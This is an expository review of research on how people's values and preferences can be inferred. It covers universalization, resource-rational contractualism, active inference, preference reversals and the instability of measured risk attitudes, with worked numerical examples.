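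A child or a machine can infer the weights from such choices by assuming that people follow the Boltzmann rule. Since the same few weights apply to everyone, what Mara does for one friend is evidence of what she would do for another. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues simulated a society of 20 people in two groups. A learner that mostly watched its own relatives and group soon inferred their weights, but stayed unsure about the other group. The model also allows moral views to change quickly, since someone who grows fond of one outsider may raise the weight she gives to all outsiders.

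The simulations show that a learner could recover such weights, but they don't test whether children do. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues also describe what the weights miss. A father may put his own child first on most days, but he should look after all the children equally when he helps on a school trip. People may refuse to trade some values against others, whatever the exchange rate. And some moral rules forbid an act whatever its consequences.

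### Learning a rule from a few examples

Adults rarely tell children exactly what a rule covers. In 2016, the philosopher Shaun Nichols and his colleagues proposed that children work it out by statistical inference. Suppose a child sees adults scold people three times, each time for dropping litter. The rule could be "don't drop litter" or the broader "don't leave litter lying around", which would also forbid walking past someone else's. If adults held the broader rule and half their scoldings were for walking past litter, the chance that all three would be for dropping it would be 1 in 8, compared with certainty under the narrower rule. The examples therefore favour the narrower rule by eight to one.

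This could explain why many people think it is worse to cause harm than to let it happen, even if nobody taught them the distinction. Someone who cared only about clean streets would have no reason to make that distinction. But the inference depends on the examples being a fair sample. If adults hold the broader rule but notice only people who drop litter, the child will learn a narrower rule than theirs.

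### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Children can learn a rule this way only if someone already enforces it. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied how people judge acts that no rule covers. In their main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. The hook does no harm if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will. In one version the others aren't interested in it, and in the other they would all like to use it but have decided not to because they are worried about the fish. Among about 600 people, 76% found John's use of the hook acceptable in the first version and 44% in the second.

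The outcome is the same in both versions, because only John uses the hook and one hook does no harm. A utility function over what happens to the fish and the fishermen therefore can't explain the difference in people's judgments. Levine and colleagues explain it by universalization, which means judging an act by what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. The words "felt free" matter because people don't do everything they are free to do. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to.

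In their model, the probability that someone finds an act acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

where n is the number of people who would act if they felt free to, U(n) is everyone's combined welfare if they all did, and U(0) is the combined welfare if nobody did. The number τ sets how much the difference in welfare matters, and β sets how inclined the person is to disapprove when there is no difference. Suppose that the loss of the fish lowers welfare by 1 and that John's own gain is too small to matter. With τ = 1.39 and β = −1.15, the formula gives 76% when only John is interested and 44% when everyone is.

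Two adjustable numbers can match any two percentages, so Levine and colleagues ran a harder test, varying the number of other interested people from 0 to 19. In one version the fish died out once 7 people used the hook, and in another once 13 did. Approval fell fastest around the threshold in each version, and the same τ and β fitted both. When the researchers replaced their idealised U with other participants' estimates of the harm, AIC, a standard measure of fit where lower is better, fell from 621 to 609.

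However, these scores cover only the 27% of participants whose answers changed with the number of interested people. Another 55% always approved of John's act and 18% always disapproved. The researchers had also excluded half of the original 700 participants for failing control questions. The formula therefore describes a minority's judgements well, in a dilemma the researchers chose to reveal universalization.

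A separate experiment makes it less likely that people disapproved because John was taking advantage of the others' sacrifice. In it, the others kept to traditional fishing out of personal commitment and didn't know that the new hook could endanger the fish. When no number of hooks could do harm, 93% approved of John using one, but only 51% did when more than five hooks would wipe out the fish. Children aged 4 to 11 also showed some sign of universalizing. They were more likely to let a boy take a stone from a path when he was the only one who wanted one than when others did too, although about four in five of those who heard both versions gave the same answer to both.

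### Jumping the queue

People also have to decide when to make exceptions to a rule they already accept. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules*, asked 301 people about 25 reasons for skipping a queue at a deli, a bathroom or an airport, such as having dropped a soup spoon, urgently needing sugar because of diabetes, or having a flight that leaves in 20 minutes. The share who approved varied gradually from case to case. If everyone had applied a strict rule against skipping, nearly all of them would have rejected every case, and if they had all made the same simple exception, such as for people who don't want what the queue is for, they would have been nearly unanimous about each case. Participants also rated how much each act would help or harm various people. Their disapproval was most closely related to how much worse off they thought people would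 be if everyone in that situation skipped the queue.

Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, tested whether people can work this out without a prompt. They showed people animations of eight characters queueing to fetch water, on 39 maps. In each, one character left the queue and headed straight for the water. All eight could do this without trouble on a map with a large pond, but they would get in one another's way on a map with a narrow path to a single well. The researchers simulated what would happen if all eight did it, and used the result to predict how acceptable people found the character's act.

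On one map, people condemned a character who pushed in, although he saved time overall and delayed the others only slightly. This may be because, in the simulation, the path would have jammed if everyone had done the same. Across all the maps, the predictions of a model that combined universalization with four measures of the actual outcome had a correlation of 0.89 with people's average judgements. The correlation fell to 0.84 without universalization, and to 0.83 with universalization but without the number of places that others lost in the queue, so actual harm mattered at least as much as universalization. No participant condemned every case, and universalization helped to predict the judgements of 64% of participants.

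### Rules as cheap substitutes for agreement

These studies suggest that people use rules, outcomes and universalization together. In *Resource-rational contractualism*, Levine, Chater and colleagues use resource rationality to explain why. They think much of moral judgement aims at what the people affected would agree to if they could bargain. Real bargaining takes too long for most purposes, so people use quicker methods that usually lead to similar answers.

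Economists often predict the result of bargaining by finding the division that maximises the product of what each person gains. Suppose two people must divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first person would not agree to it. If the first person gets x tokens, the product is x × 2(10 − x), which is largest when x is 5. The first person then gets $5 and the second gets $10.

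Talking takes more effort than any other way of reaching an agreement. People can save effort by imagining the conversation, or by universalizing, which Levine, Chater and colleagues treat as imagining which rule everyone would accept. Reusing weights they have already settled on for one another's welfare takes even less effort, and following a rule takes the least. The theory explains why these weights change with a person's role. A nursery teacher gives great weight to his pupils' welfare at work and much less when he visits his parents for the holidays, because he agreed to look after the children only at work. The theory also predicts that people will rely less on rules when a case is unusual or the stakes are high.

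In *When rules are over-ruled*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether people imagine such a bargain. In their story, someone can earn a large sum by painting a neighbour's house blue while the neighbour cannot be reached. People tended to approve if the painter gave the neighbour a large enough share of the money, as though they had considered what the neighbour would have accepted. A model of imagined bargaining fitted their judgements better than models based on rules or on total welfare.

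Levine, Chater and colleagues accept that the theory leaves some judgements unexplained. Some people condemn harmless acts, such as eating certain foods, when there is nobody to bargain with. Bargaining theory also implies that terrible pay is acceptable if a desperate worker agrees to it, because both sides gain, but many people think the employer does wrong. Levine, Chater and colleagues suggest that people may be applying rules they would accept if they didn't know whether they would end up as the worker or the employer. That is plausible, but it moves the theory away from what the actual worker and employer would agree to.

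*The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the theory, objects that the methods may not form a neat hierarchy, and that the capacity to compute doesn't by itself determine which one people use. The fishing study gives this objection some support. All its participants faced the same kind of problem, but most never changed their answer, and about a quarter universalized.

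### A toolbox for AI systems

In 2025, Levine, Franklin and colleagues proposed in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that AI systems should choose among these methods too. Their formula tells a system to use the method m with the highest value of

E[∏ Δuᵢ(xₘ)] − C(m)

where xₘ is the arrangement that the method recommends, Δuᵢ is what person i gains from it compared with no cooperation, ∏ multiplies these gains together, E takes the average over what the system is unsure of, and C is the cost of using the method.

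The formula has a flaw, because its answer depends on the units. Suppose a rule gives two people gains of 2 and 3 and costs 1 to apply, while a simulated negotiation gives them 4 and 3 and costs 8. The rule scores 6 − 1 = 5 and the negotiation 12 − 8 = 4, so the system should follow the rule. If we measure everything in units half as large, the gains and costs double. The rule then scores 24 − 2 = 22 and the negotiation 48 − 16 = 32, so the system should negotiate, although the situation hasn't changed. Levine, Franklin and colleagues present the formula as only one way to state the problem, and their experiment doesn't use it.

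They tested the general idea with prompts. They developed the prompts on 130 cases, then wrote 240 more about decisions that AI agents might face, such as whether to open a protected file when its owner, a research collaborator, can't be reached. In the 120 easy cases, following the usual rule was the right answer. In the 120 hard cases, breaking it would benefit everyone, including the person it protects. They gave four language models four kinds of prompt, with instructions to simply decide, to apply rules, to simulate a negotiation, or to choose between rules and negotiation according to how unusual the case was and how much was at stake.

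All the prompts were nearly perfect on the easy cases. On the hard cases, the rule-based prompt did badly, while the negotiation prompt was nearly perfect but produced the most text. The prompt that let the model choose fell in between on both accuracy and length. Its benefit was clearest for o4-mini, the smallest model.

The researchers wrote the correct answers themselves and defined them as what the parties would agree to, so the experiment can't show that the answers are morally right. It does show that models can reason this way when told to, and that doing so only when necessary saves computation.

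### Writing a rule as a penalty

A defender of a single utility function can reply that it can include moral rules. In an appendix, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues write a person's basic utility as R − δD, where R is her welfare, D measures how badly an act breaks a rule, and δ is how much she minds breaking it. If the penalty δD for jumping a queue is 5, she will jump it only when she would gain more than 5 in welfare. She can therefore break the rule in an emergency, though a very large penalty would work almost like an absolute ban.

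A fixed penalty for cutting in line can't produce the exceptions people make. Awad and colleagues point out that a diner can usually go to the front for a glass of tap water but probably not for a soda, even if both delay the queue equally. If each drink is worth 2 to the diner and adds 1 to the others' wait, any fixed penalty that rules out the soda also rules out the water, so the penalty would have to depend on what the queue is for.

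A penalty also leaves out the reason for a rule. Suppose a learner sees people condemn the new hook at a lake where it threatens the fish, and infers that they attach a penalty to using it. It will then wrongly predict that they would also condemn the hook at a lake where it does no harm. De Font-Reaulx made a similar point about Miriam's flu vaccine.

Some rules depend on what another person would accept. In an example from Levine, Chater and colleagues, a hungry worker wonders whether to take a granola bar from a coworker's desk. Taking it is fine only if she would say yes. To cover this, the penalty would have to depend on what the coworker thinks.

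The defender can include all of this by letting the penalty depend on the purpose of the queue, the number of people who want to use the hook and the colleague's likely answer. This function could stay the same for years, and no choice would refute it. But working out the penalty would then require the same universalizing or imagined bargaining that the function was supposed to replace. To predict a new case, a learner would need to know how the person arrives at the penalties, not just how large past ones were.

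Consequentialists, who think only outcomes matter morally, have a better reply. Several psychologists, including Joshua Greene, have argued that people use rules as a quick substitute for working out which act would do the most good, and make exceptions when following the rule would do harm. Universalization seems to fit, since U(n) is a measure of welfare. In another of the fishing experiments, John ran a tour boat, so he would lose nothing if everyone adopted a motor oil that could destroy the fish. People judged him much as they had judged him as a fisherman, which suggests they cared about everyone's welfare and not just his.

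But universalization depends on outcomes that never happen, because everyone knows that John will be the only one to use the hook. A consequentialist can answer that people are judging the general policy of allowing the hook. On that view, morality still depends on outcomes, but a learner that observed only what happened at the lake could not tell why people condemned John in one version and not the other.

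Promises are also disputed. Levine, Chater and colleagues argue that if people cared only about total welfare, they would break a promise whenever doing so helped someone else slightly more than it hurt the person they had promised. Most people think they need that person's permission to break it. A consequentialist can reply that promises are useful only if people can rely on them. This reply works well for promises but less well for the painted house, where approval depended on how much of the money the neighbour got. A dollar adds about as much to total welfare whether the painter or the neighbour receives it, so a consequentialist could match these judgments only by valuing a fair division for its own sake.

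## Preferences as expectations: the active inference account

Active inference, a theory that the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, represents both preferences and expectations as probabilities, even though people often expect what they don't want. An agent has a model of how outcomes arise and a probability distribution over outcomes, called its prior preference. It acts to bring about the outcomes that its prior preference makes probable. For example, a person's body is nearly always close to 37°C, so being cold is an improbable state for her, and she puts on a coat to return to a probable one. The theory doesn't need a separate reward for warmth to explain this.

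### Acting to make a prediction come true

Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, start from the fact that an animal can survive only in a limited range of states. A fish, for example, dies out of water. An animal therefore has to avoid sensations that are improbable for its kind. The theory measures the improbability of a sensation by its surprise, −ln P, where P is the sensation's probability. This is separate from the feeling of surprise. A sensation with a probability of 0.9 has a surprise of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of 4.6.

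An animal can't calculate surprise directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. It can calculate free energy, a quantity that is never lower than surprise, from its own model of those causes. It can reduce free energy through perception, by changing its beliefs to fit its sensations, or through action, by making its sensations fit what it believes.

Friends of Friston and his co-authors objected that if people act to minimize surprise, they should find a dark room and stay there. Friston and his co-authors replied that this describes going to bed well, but that it can't last, because a person in a dark room soon gets thirsty, and severe thirst is an improbable state for someone who survives.

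They tested the idea on a standard problem in which a car has to park near the top of a hill but is too weak to drive straight up, so it must first reverse up the opposite slope to gain momentum. They built a training world whose forces carried the car to the right place, and a simulated agent experienced 16 trials there without acting and came to expect that motion. The ordinary world lacked those forces, so the agent used the engine to produce the motion it expected, and it reached the goal even when a simulated wind pushed the car. When the researchers lowered the agent's confidence in its expectations, the car rocked back and forth cautiously, and when they lowered it further, the car stayed at the bottom.

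The agent had no reward function. The researchers instead gave it a goal through its experience, by choosing where the training world would carry the car.

### Preferred outcomes and information

To plan, an agent needs a version of free energy for outcomes that haven't happened yet. Sweeney, Ruiz-Serra and Harré (2025), in *Decision, Inference, and Information*, write the expected free energy of an action a as

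G(a) = −E[ln P(o)] − E[information gain]

where P(o) is the prior preference for outcome o, and E averages over the outcomes the agent forecasts if it takes the action. Lower is better. The first term is low when the action will probably lead to preferred outcomes. Information gain measures how far an outcome would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state of the world.

Suppose Mara's prior preference gives a good lunch a probability of 0.9 and a bad one 0.1. Her usual café serves a good lunch half the time, at random. A new café is either always good or always bad, and she thinks these equally likely. The first term is the same for both cafés, −(0.5 × ln 0.9 + 0.5 × ln 0.1) = 1.20. One lunch at the new café would raise her belief in the truth about it from 0.5 to 1, a gain of ln 2 = 0.69. Another lunch at the usual café would teach her nothing. So G is 1.20 for the usual café and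 0.51 for the new one, and she tries the new one.

Someone who only wanted good lunches but planned ahead would also try the new café, because she could go back if it was good. She would have no such reason on her last day in town, but expected free energy would still be lower for the new café, even if the usual one had improved and now served a good lunch 60% of the time (0.51 against 0.98).

The standard active inference agent plans as if it won't learn anything on the way, and the information term partly makes up for that. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) proves that, under certain assumptions, the term lowers the upper limit on how much reward the agent can lose compared with an ideal planner. This doesn't determine how much the agent loses in practice, and one of the assumptions is that the agent's preferences are strong enough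 to stop information from distracting it. Multiplying all the rewards by λ reduces the weight on information, relative to the rewards, to 1/λ. On her last day, Mara would choose the better café only if her prior preference favoured a good lunch by more than 1,024 to 1.

### Turning rewards into expectations

Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, translate between the two languages with the formula

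ln P(o) = βR(o) + constant

where R is the reward, β sets how strongly the agent prefers rewarding outcomes, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. When Mara is full, she picks fruit 75% of the time. If her prior preference is 75% fruit and 25% doughnut, the logarithms are −0.29 and −1.39, which differ by 1.10. With β = 1, this is the same 1.1 units of utility that a learner using the Boltzmann rule would infer. In active inference, though, the number describes an expectation and not the strength of a want. A full Mara expects to be someone who eats fruit three times in four, and she acts accordingly.

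The theories still make different predictions. Suppose a vending machine gives fruit 75% of the time and a doughnut otherwise. Someone who maximises expected utility and prefers fruit will choose certain fruit over the machine, because a lottery can't be worth more than its best prize. When an agent can see the state of the world, Da Costa and colleagues' formula for G measures the mismatch between the outcome probabilities the agent forecasts and those it prefers. The machine matches Mara's prior preference exactly, so its G is 0, while G for certain fruit is −ln 0.75 = 0.29. She should favour the machine because its G is lower, but no utility function that ranks fruit above doughnuts allows that choice.

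This difference disappears as β grows, because the prior preference then gives all its probability to the best outcomes. Da Costa and colleagues prove that in this limit active inference can maximise reward, provided the agent knows how its actions lead to outcomes and infers the state of the world exactly. The standard version does so only when planning one step ahead. Suppose Mara can go to a stall that has fruit 70% of the time, or to a food hall that always has fruit, equally likely to be on the left or the right. She will see which side it is on when she gets there. The standard version compares sequences of actions fixed in advance. "Food hall, then left" and "food hall, then right" each succeed half the time, so it picks the stall. A newer version, called sophisticated inference, works backwards from the last choice and accounts for her looking before she turns. It therefore picks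 the food hall, and it maximises reward over any finite number of steps.

### Habit or preference?

Active inference also gives the agent a habit, in the form of a prior over actions. Sweeney and colleagues derive the choice rule

P(a) ∝ π₀(a) exp(−γG(a))

where π₀(a) is how likely the agent is to take the action out of habit, and γ, the precision, sets how much expected free energy matters relative to habit.

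Suppose the fruit is always on Mara's left, γ is 1 and she has nothing to learn from either food. Her log-odds of choosing fruit are then the log-odds from her habit of reaching left plus the log-odds from her prior preference. Any split of 1.10 between the two produces the same behaviour.

| Source of the 1.10 | Habit of reaching left | Prior preference for fruit | Chooses fruit | Chooses fruit after the foods swap places |
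|---|---|---|---|---|
| All preference | 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| All habit | 75% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Half each | 63% | 63% | 75% | 50% |

A learner can't tell which row is true if the fruit is always on the left, however long it watches her. Precision adds to the problem, since a 63% preference with no habit also produces 75% if γ is 2. Swapping the foods distinguishes the three rows because the habit is tied to an action and the preference to an outcome. Psychologists spoil the outcome to test for habits for the same reason.

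Watching Mara when she is hungry helps only partly. Her log-odds fall from 1.10 when full to −1.10 when hungry, so if her habit and precision are the same in both states, her preference must have fallen by 2.20. It could have gone from 1.10 to −1.10 with no habit, or from 0 to −2.20 with a habit worth 1.10. In the second case she is indifferent when full, and a machine that brought her fruit after lunch would not benefit her.

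The habit term isn't evidence for active inference over reward-based theories. Moskovitz and colleagues' simulated agent maximises reward minus a penalty for departing from a simple default way of behaving. For a single choice with a fixed default, this gives a formula of the same form, with reward in place of −G.

### A rival to utility or a change of notation?

Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value*, call reward theories somewhat tautological because they explain behaviour as maximising value, when value is just whatever the behaviour maximises. The paper proposes replacing rewards with prior beliefs about the states an agent will occupy, and asking where those beliefs come from.

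Proponents of active inference connect the treatment of preferences as expectations to the complete class theorem, a result in statistics. A decision rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. The theorem implies, under certain conditions, that every admissible rule is the best one for some pair of beliefs and losses. The pair need not be unique. Suppose one walker thinks rain is 60% likely, and carrying an umbrella would make her 5 units better off if it rains and 5 worse off if it doesn't. She compares an expected gain of 0.6 × 5 = 3 with an expected loss of 0.4 × 5 = 2 and takes the umbrella. Another walker thinks rain is only 20% likely but hates getting wet, so the umbrella would make him 30 units better off if it rains and 5 worse off if it doesn't. He compares 0.2 × 30 = 6 with 0.8 × 5 = 4 and takes it too. An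 observer who saw only this choice couldn't tell whether a walker took the umbrella because rain seemed likely or because getting wet would be especially bad.

Active inference resolves the ambiguity by representing preferences as beliefs. This is a modeling choice, and on its own it can't be evidence that people have expectations where economists thought they had wants.

Friston and colleagues argue that some prior beliefs have no equivalent in value. A guard might expect to walk round three rooms in a loop all night. If he always moved to a more valuable room, each room would have to be worth more than the last, which is impossible in a loop. However, this rules out only values that depend on his current room alone. Da Costa and colleagues point out that a reward can also depend on the previous state and action, so rewarding each move to the next room would keep him walking.

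The meaning of "expectation" has also changed since 2009. The agent in the car had one model, which predicted that it would reach the goal. In Sweeney and colleagues' version, the agent has a forecast of what each action will lead to and a separate distribution for its goals. A thirsty hiker may forecast a 1% chance of finding water in the next hour while her prior preference assigns 99% to finding it. The 99% is a utility written as a probability, not an expectation in the ordinary sense, and Sweeney and colleagues recover a utility function by taking the logarithm of the preference distribution.

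Written this way, active inference is closer to the single-function view than to its critics. But it measures preferences on the same scale as information, whereas the unit of a utility function is arbitrary. Doubling every log preference therefore makes Mara less willing to give up a good lunch to learn about a new café.

### Where prior preferences come from

Under this theory, values could still depend on context if prior preferences change with experience or bodily state. Researchers disagree about how to set these preferences, and Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) note in *Prior preferences in active inference agents* that the question has had hardly any attention. They gave four simulated agents the same destination in a grid but different prior preferences. The agents that also preferred intermediate steps performed best overall but learned less about how their world worked. An observer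 could easily mistake those steps for goals in themselves.

In *Active inference* (2019), Noor Sajid and colleagues let agents learn their preferences by counting outcomes. Suppose Mara starts with a count of 1 each for fruit and doughnuts, then eats fruit eight times and a doughnut twice. Her counts are now 9 and 3, so her prior preference for fruit is 9/12, or 75%. Under this rule, she prefers fruit because she has eaten it more often, much as a habit in Kevin Miller's model grows with repetition.

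Counting how often outcomes occur can't fully explain preferences. If it did, someone who had frequent migraines would come to prefer them. The 2009 paper by Friston and colleagues is open to this objection, since it describes rewards as just sensory states that an agent visits often. A defender can answer that evolution gave people strong expectations about their bodies, which a few years of migraines won't overturn. This is plausible, but it means that inherited drives explain much more than counting does about which outcomes people seek.

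An active inference model can represent Mara's hunger in two ways. She might have one prior preference when she is full and another when she is hungry, as a shard theorist would expect. Or she might have a single, stable preference about her blood sugar and choose whichever food she expects to keep it in range. The second version is a utility function that includes hunger in its description of outcomes. Active inference allows both, so it doesn't by itself determine whether values are contextual.

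### Can anyone test it?

Many critics complain that active inference is unfalsifiable. Like resource rationality, it can fit almost anything Mara does if a researcher can choose any prior preference. Friston and colleagues' criticism that reward theories are tautological therefore applies to their own theory too. They came close to saying so in 2009, when they wrote that an animal exists because it keeps to a small range of states, and keeps to them because it exists, so calling it optimal would be tautological.

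The complaint applies to the general principle but not to every model built on it. Sweeney and colleagues treat the idea that agents minimise expected free energy as an assumption about how they decide, comparable to the assumption that they maximise expected utility. Researchers can test either assumption by predicting choices in one task from preferences measured in another. Evidence that people explore and keep their options open fits active inference. But as Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge, exploring usually earns more reward in the long run, so a patient reward maximiser would explore too, and the vending machine would be a better test.

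Some researchers have tried to infer prior preferences from behaviour. In *Human visual exploration reduces uncertainty about the sensed world*, Berk Mirza and colleagues recorded where people looked as they uncovered parts of a scene, over five blocks of 100 trials. They estimated each person's preferences, precision and bias towards simple ways of searching. They then simulated 100 trials using one participant's estimates and checked that their method could recover those values. This is a useful check on the method, but it would succeed even if real people didn't choose this way, because the model itself generated the simulated choices.

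In *Prior Preference Learning from Experts*, Shin, Kim and Hwang (2021) instead learn a prior preference from expert demonstrations, which they present as a new approach to inverse reinforcement learning. Like earlier approaches, it will count an expert's habits as preferences unless the model includes a habit term.

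## How stable preferences are across methods and over time

If Mara has one utility function, every sound method should produce the same ranking of her options, whether a researcher asks her to choose between two things or to price each one, and whether he asks in March or in September. The budget experiments that favour a single function can't test this, because they mostly record one kind of choice in one sitting. Psychologists and economists have therefore measured the same people with different methods and on different days, most often to assess their willingness to take risks.

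### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of bets that paid about the same on average. The P-bet gave a very good chance of a modest prize, and the $-bet gave a poor chance of a large one. Many people chose to play the P-bet but asked for more money to give up the $-bet, which psychologists call a preference reversal. In a pair that economists later used, the P-bet wins $4 with a chance of 35/36 and otherwise loses $1, for an average payoff of $3.86. The $-bet wins $16 with a chance of 11/36 and otherwise loses $1.50, for an average payoff of $3.85.

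*Preference Reversal*, a textbook chapter, describes someone who values the $-bet at $5 and the P-bet at $3. If those prices are right, she likes the $-bet exactly as much as $5 and the P-bet exactly as much as $3. She prefers $5 to $3, so by transitivity she should prefer the $-bet. If she chooses the P-bet, either her preferences are circular or her prices and her choice don't reflect the same preferences.

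Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments designed to discredit this result as it applied to economics. People still reversed their preferences, even when their earnings depended on their answers. With those incentives, people chose the P-bet 99 times and priced the $-bet higher in 69 of those cases. They chose the $-bet 174 times and priced the P-bet higher in only 22.

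Careless answers would produce some reversals, but people chose the P-bet 36% of the time and priced it higher only 18% of the time. Carelessness can explain that gap only if people are much more careless when they choose than when they price. Collins and James (2015) attribute reversals to a mixture of random choice and how people have to respond. Loomes and Pogrebna also allowed for randomness in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* and found that people's choices were largely consistent with one another, as were their prices, but the choices were inconsistent with the prices. A common explanation is that someone naming a price starts from the prize, since both are in dollars, and then doesn't lower it enough for the chance of losing, which inflates the price of the $-bet.

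Reversals can fade with practice. In 1996 James Cox and Grether had people bid for the bets in repeated auctions, and after five rounds their bids mostly agreed with their choices. A defender of utility functions can say that these people had a stable preference all along and learned to express it, while a critic can say that they formed it during the auctions. A researcher could test these explanations by training similar people in different kinds of auction and checking whether they ended up with the same prices.

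### Prices that follow an arbitrary number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked 55 business students to write the last two digits of their social security number next to six products, as if it were a price in dollars. The students said whether they would buy each product at that price, then stated the most they would pay. Those with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% of the students offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball. An irrelevant number shifted the general level of their offers, but they still ranked related products sensibly.

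Later experiments produced weaker effects. When Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the procedure in 2012, the arbitrary number had very little influence on what people would pay for ordinary goods and none on what they would pay for gambles. In 2014 Maniadis and two other economists repeated another of the original experiments, in which people named a price for listening to unpleasant noises, and found a much smaller effect. Arbitrary numbers probably shift some valuations, but by less than the keyboard prices suggest.

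Slovic and others concluded from results like these that people often construct a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already have. Kanwal and Tran (2026) base a proposal for AI on this view in *Constructive Alignment*. They cite the finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. They also review evidence that choosing something makes people value it more afterwards, mainly when they didn't already have a strong preference. A preference learner that asked Nadia fifty questions about two careers she had barely considered might therefore help to create the preferences it reported.

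### Many measures of one attitude

Risk is a good test case because economists have many ways of measuring people's attitudes to it. In one task, a person decides how many of 100 boxes to collect. Each box pays €0.50, but one of them contains a bomb that destroys all the winnings. In another, she picks one of six gambles, from a certain €9 up to an even chance of €24 or nothing. If her utility for money is the square root of the amount, she should collect 33 boxes in the first task and pick the even chance of €4.50 or €18 in the second. Someone who collects 50 boxes, as a person who cared only about average winnings would, and then takes the certain €9 is showing different attitudes to risk in the two tasks.

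Holzmeister and Stefan, in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, gave 198 students both of these tasks and two others. For each task, they worked out the range of risk attitudes that could explain a student's choice, and counted two tasks as consistent if the ranges overlapped. Students were consistent on an average of 2.8 of the six pairs of tasks, while simulated students who chose at random averaged 1.3. The results looked much like a simulation in which each person copied the answer to each task from a different, randomly picked participant.

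The students also rated how risky their choices were, and on average gave higher ratings in the tasks where they had taken more risk. Holzmeister and Stefan argue that the students knew they were taking different risks, so we shouldn't assume that they were trying and failing to apply the same attitude to risk in every task. This is a reasonable warning, although someone can know that a choice was risky without having decided that more risk was appropriate in that task than in the last one.

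In *The Risk Elicitation Puzzle* (2017), Andreas Pedroni and his colleagues compared six tasks in a sample of 1,507 people and found substantial inconsistency across them, even after allowing for measurement error and people's skill with numbers. Holzmeister and Stefan report that the study also found no evidence that people consistently followed either expected utility or prospect theory across tasks.

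In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 spend a day in Basel or Berlin completing 39 measures of risk preference. Some measures came from tasks with gambles or games. Others came from questionnaires that asked people how willing they were to take risks, or how often they did risky things such as smoking and gambling. The researchers then calculated the correlations between measures. A correlation of 1 would mean that two measures separate cautious people from bold ones in exactly the same way, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

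| Measures compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Questionnaires about willingness, with one another | 0.20 |
| Reports of risky activities, with one another | 0.18 |
| Tasks, with one another | 0.08 |
| Questionnaires about willingness, with tasks | 0.06 |

A statistical analysis found one general factor behind the questionnaires and, to a lesser degree, the reports of risky activities. People who scored high on it tended to take more risks of many kinds, much as people who do well on one intelligence test tend to do well on others. The factor explained almost nothing about what people did in the tasks. This is awkward for economists, who have usually trusted choices with money at stake more than survey answers. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk preferences and field behavior*, note that researchers have had mixed success using risk aversion to predict behavior outside the laboratory.

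### When noise looks like disagreement

Different tasks could give conflicting results even if everyone had a perfectly stable attitude to risk. Suppose Mara has a 75% chance of choosing fruit when she is full. If we offer her the same choice after lunch on two days, her answers will differ 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time, although her preferences haven't changed. This kind of noise in any test lowers its correlation with other measures.

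Psychologists correct for this with the formula

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a test's reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that doesn't come from random error. Researchers often estimate it by giving the same people the test twice and correlating the scores. When 109 of Frey and colleagues' participants repeated the measures after six months, the average correlation between a person's two scores was 0.46 for tasks and 0.68 for questionnaires about willingness. With these averages, the correlation between tasks rises from 0.08 to 0.08 ÷ 0.46 = 0.17, and the correlation between questionnaires rises from 0.20 to 0.20 ÷ 0.68 = 0.29. Noise therefore hides about half of the agreement between tasks, but there was little agreement to hide.

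These figures are rough because they average over measures that differ. Frey and colleagues corrected each pair separately and still found a clear gap between the tasks and everything else. They also warn that the correction is untrustworthy for very noisy tests. If two tasks each have a reliability of 0.2 and happen to correlate at 0.25 in a small sample, the corrected correlation is 1.25, above the maximum possible value of 1. Using a retest after six months also makes the correction too large, because it counts any real change in a person as noise.

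Noise can also bias a measurement in one direction. Suppose a cautious person would take the safe option in eight questions out of ten. If she loses concentration and answers half the questions at random, she will take it 6.5 times on average (0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 5), and a researcher will conclude that she is less cautious than she is. *Cognitive abilities affect decision errors but not risk preferences* (2022) points out that in most tasks researchers often mistake random choices for a taste for risk.

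### The same people years later

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined 33 long-running studies, covering 579,114 respondents, to examine how stable measures of risk preference are over time and how well they agree with each other. Like Frey and colleagues, they found that different kinds of measure hardly agreed, with correlations of about 0.1 or less. The reliability of the measures explained less than 1% of the variation in how well pairs of them agreed, so noise isn't the main reason for the disagreement.

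To study change over time, they used a model that separates noise from change. In a simple form, the correlation between a person's scores t years apart is

r(t) = reliability × (1 − c + c × sᵗ)

where c is the share of the real differences between people that can change, and s is how much of that part carries over from one year to the next. Suppose reliability is 0.61, half of the differences can change, and s is 0.8. The correlation is 0.55 after one year and 0.34 after ten, and it never falls below 0.31. If nothing but noise were at work, it would be 0.61 after one year and still 0.61 after ten.

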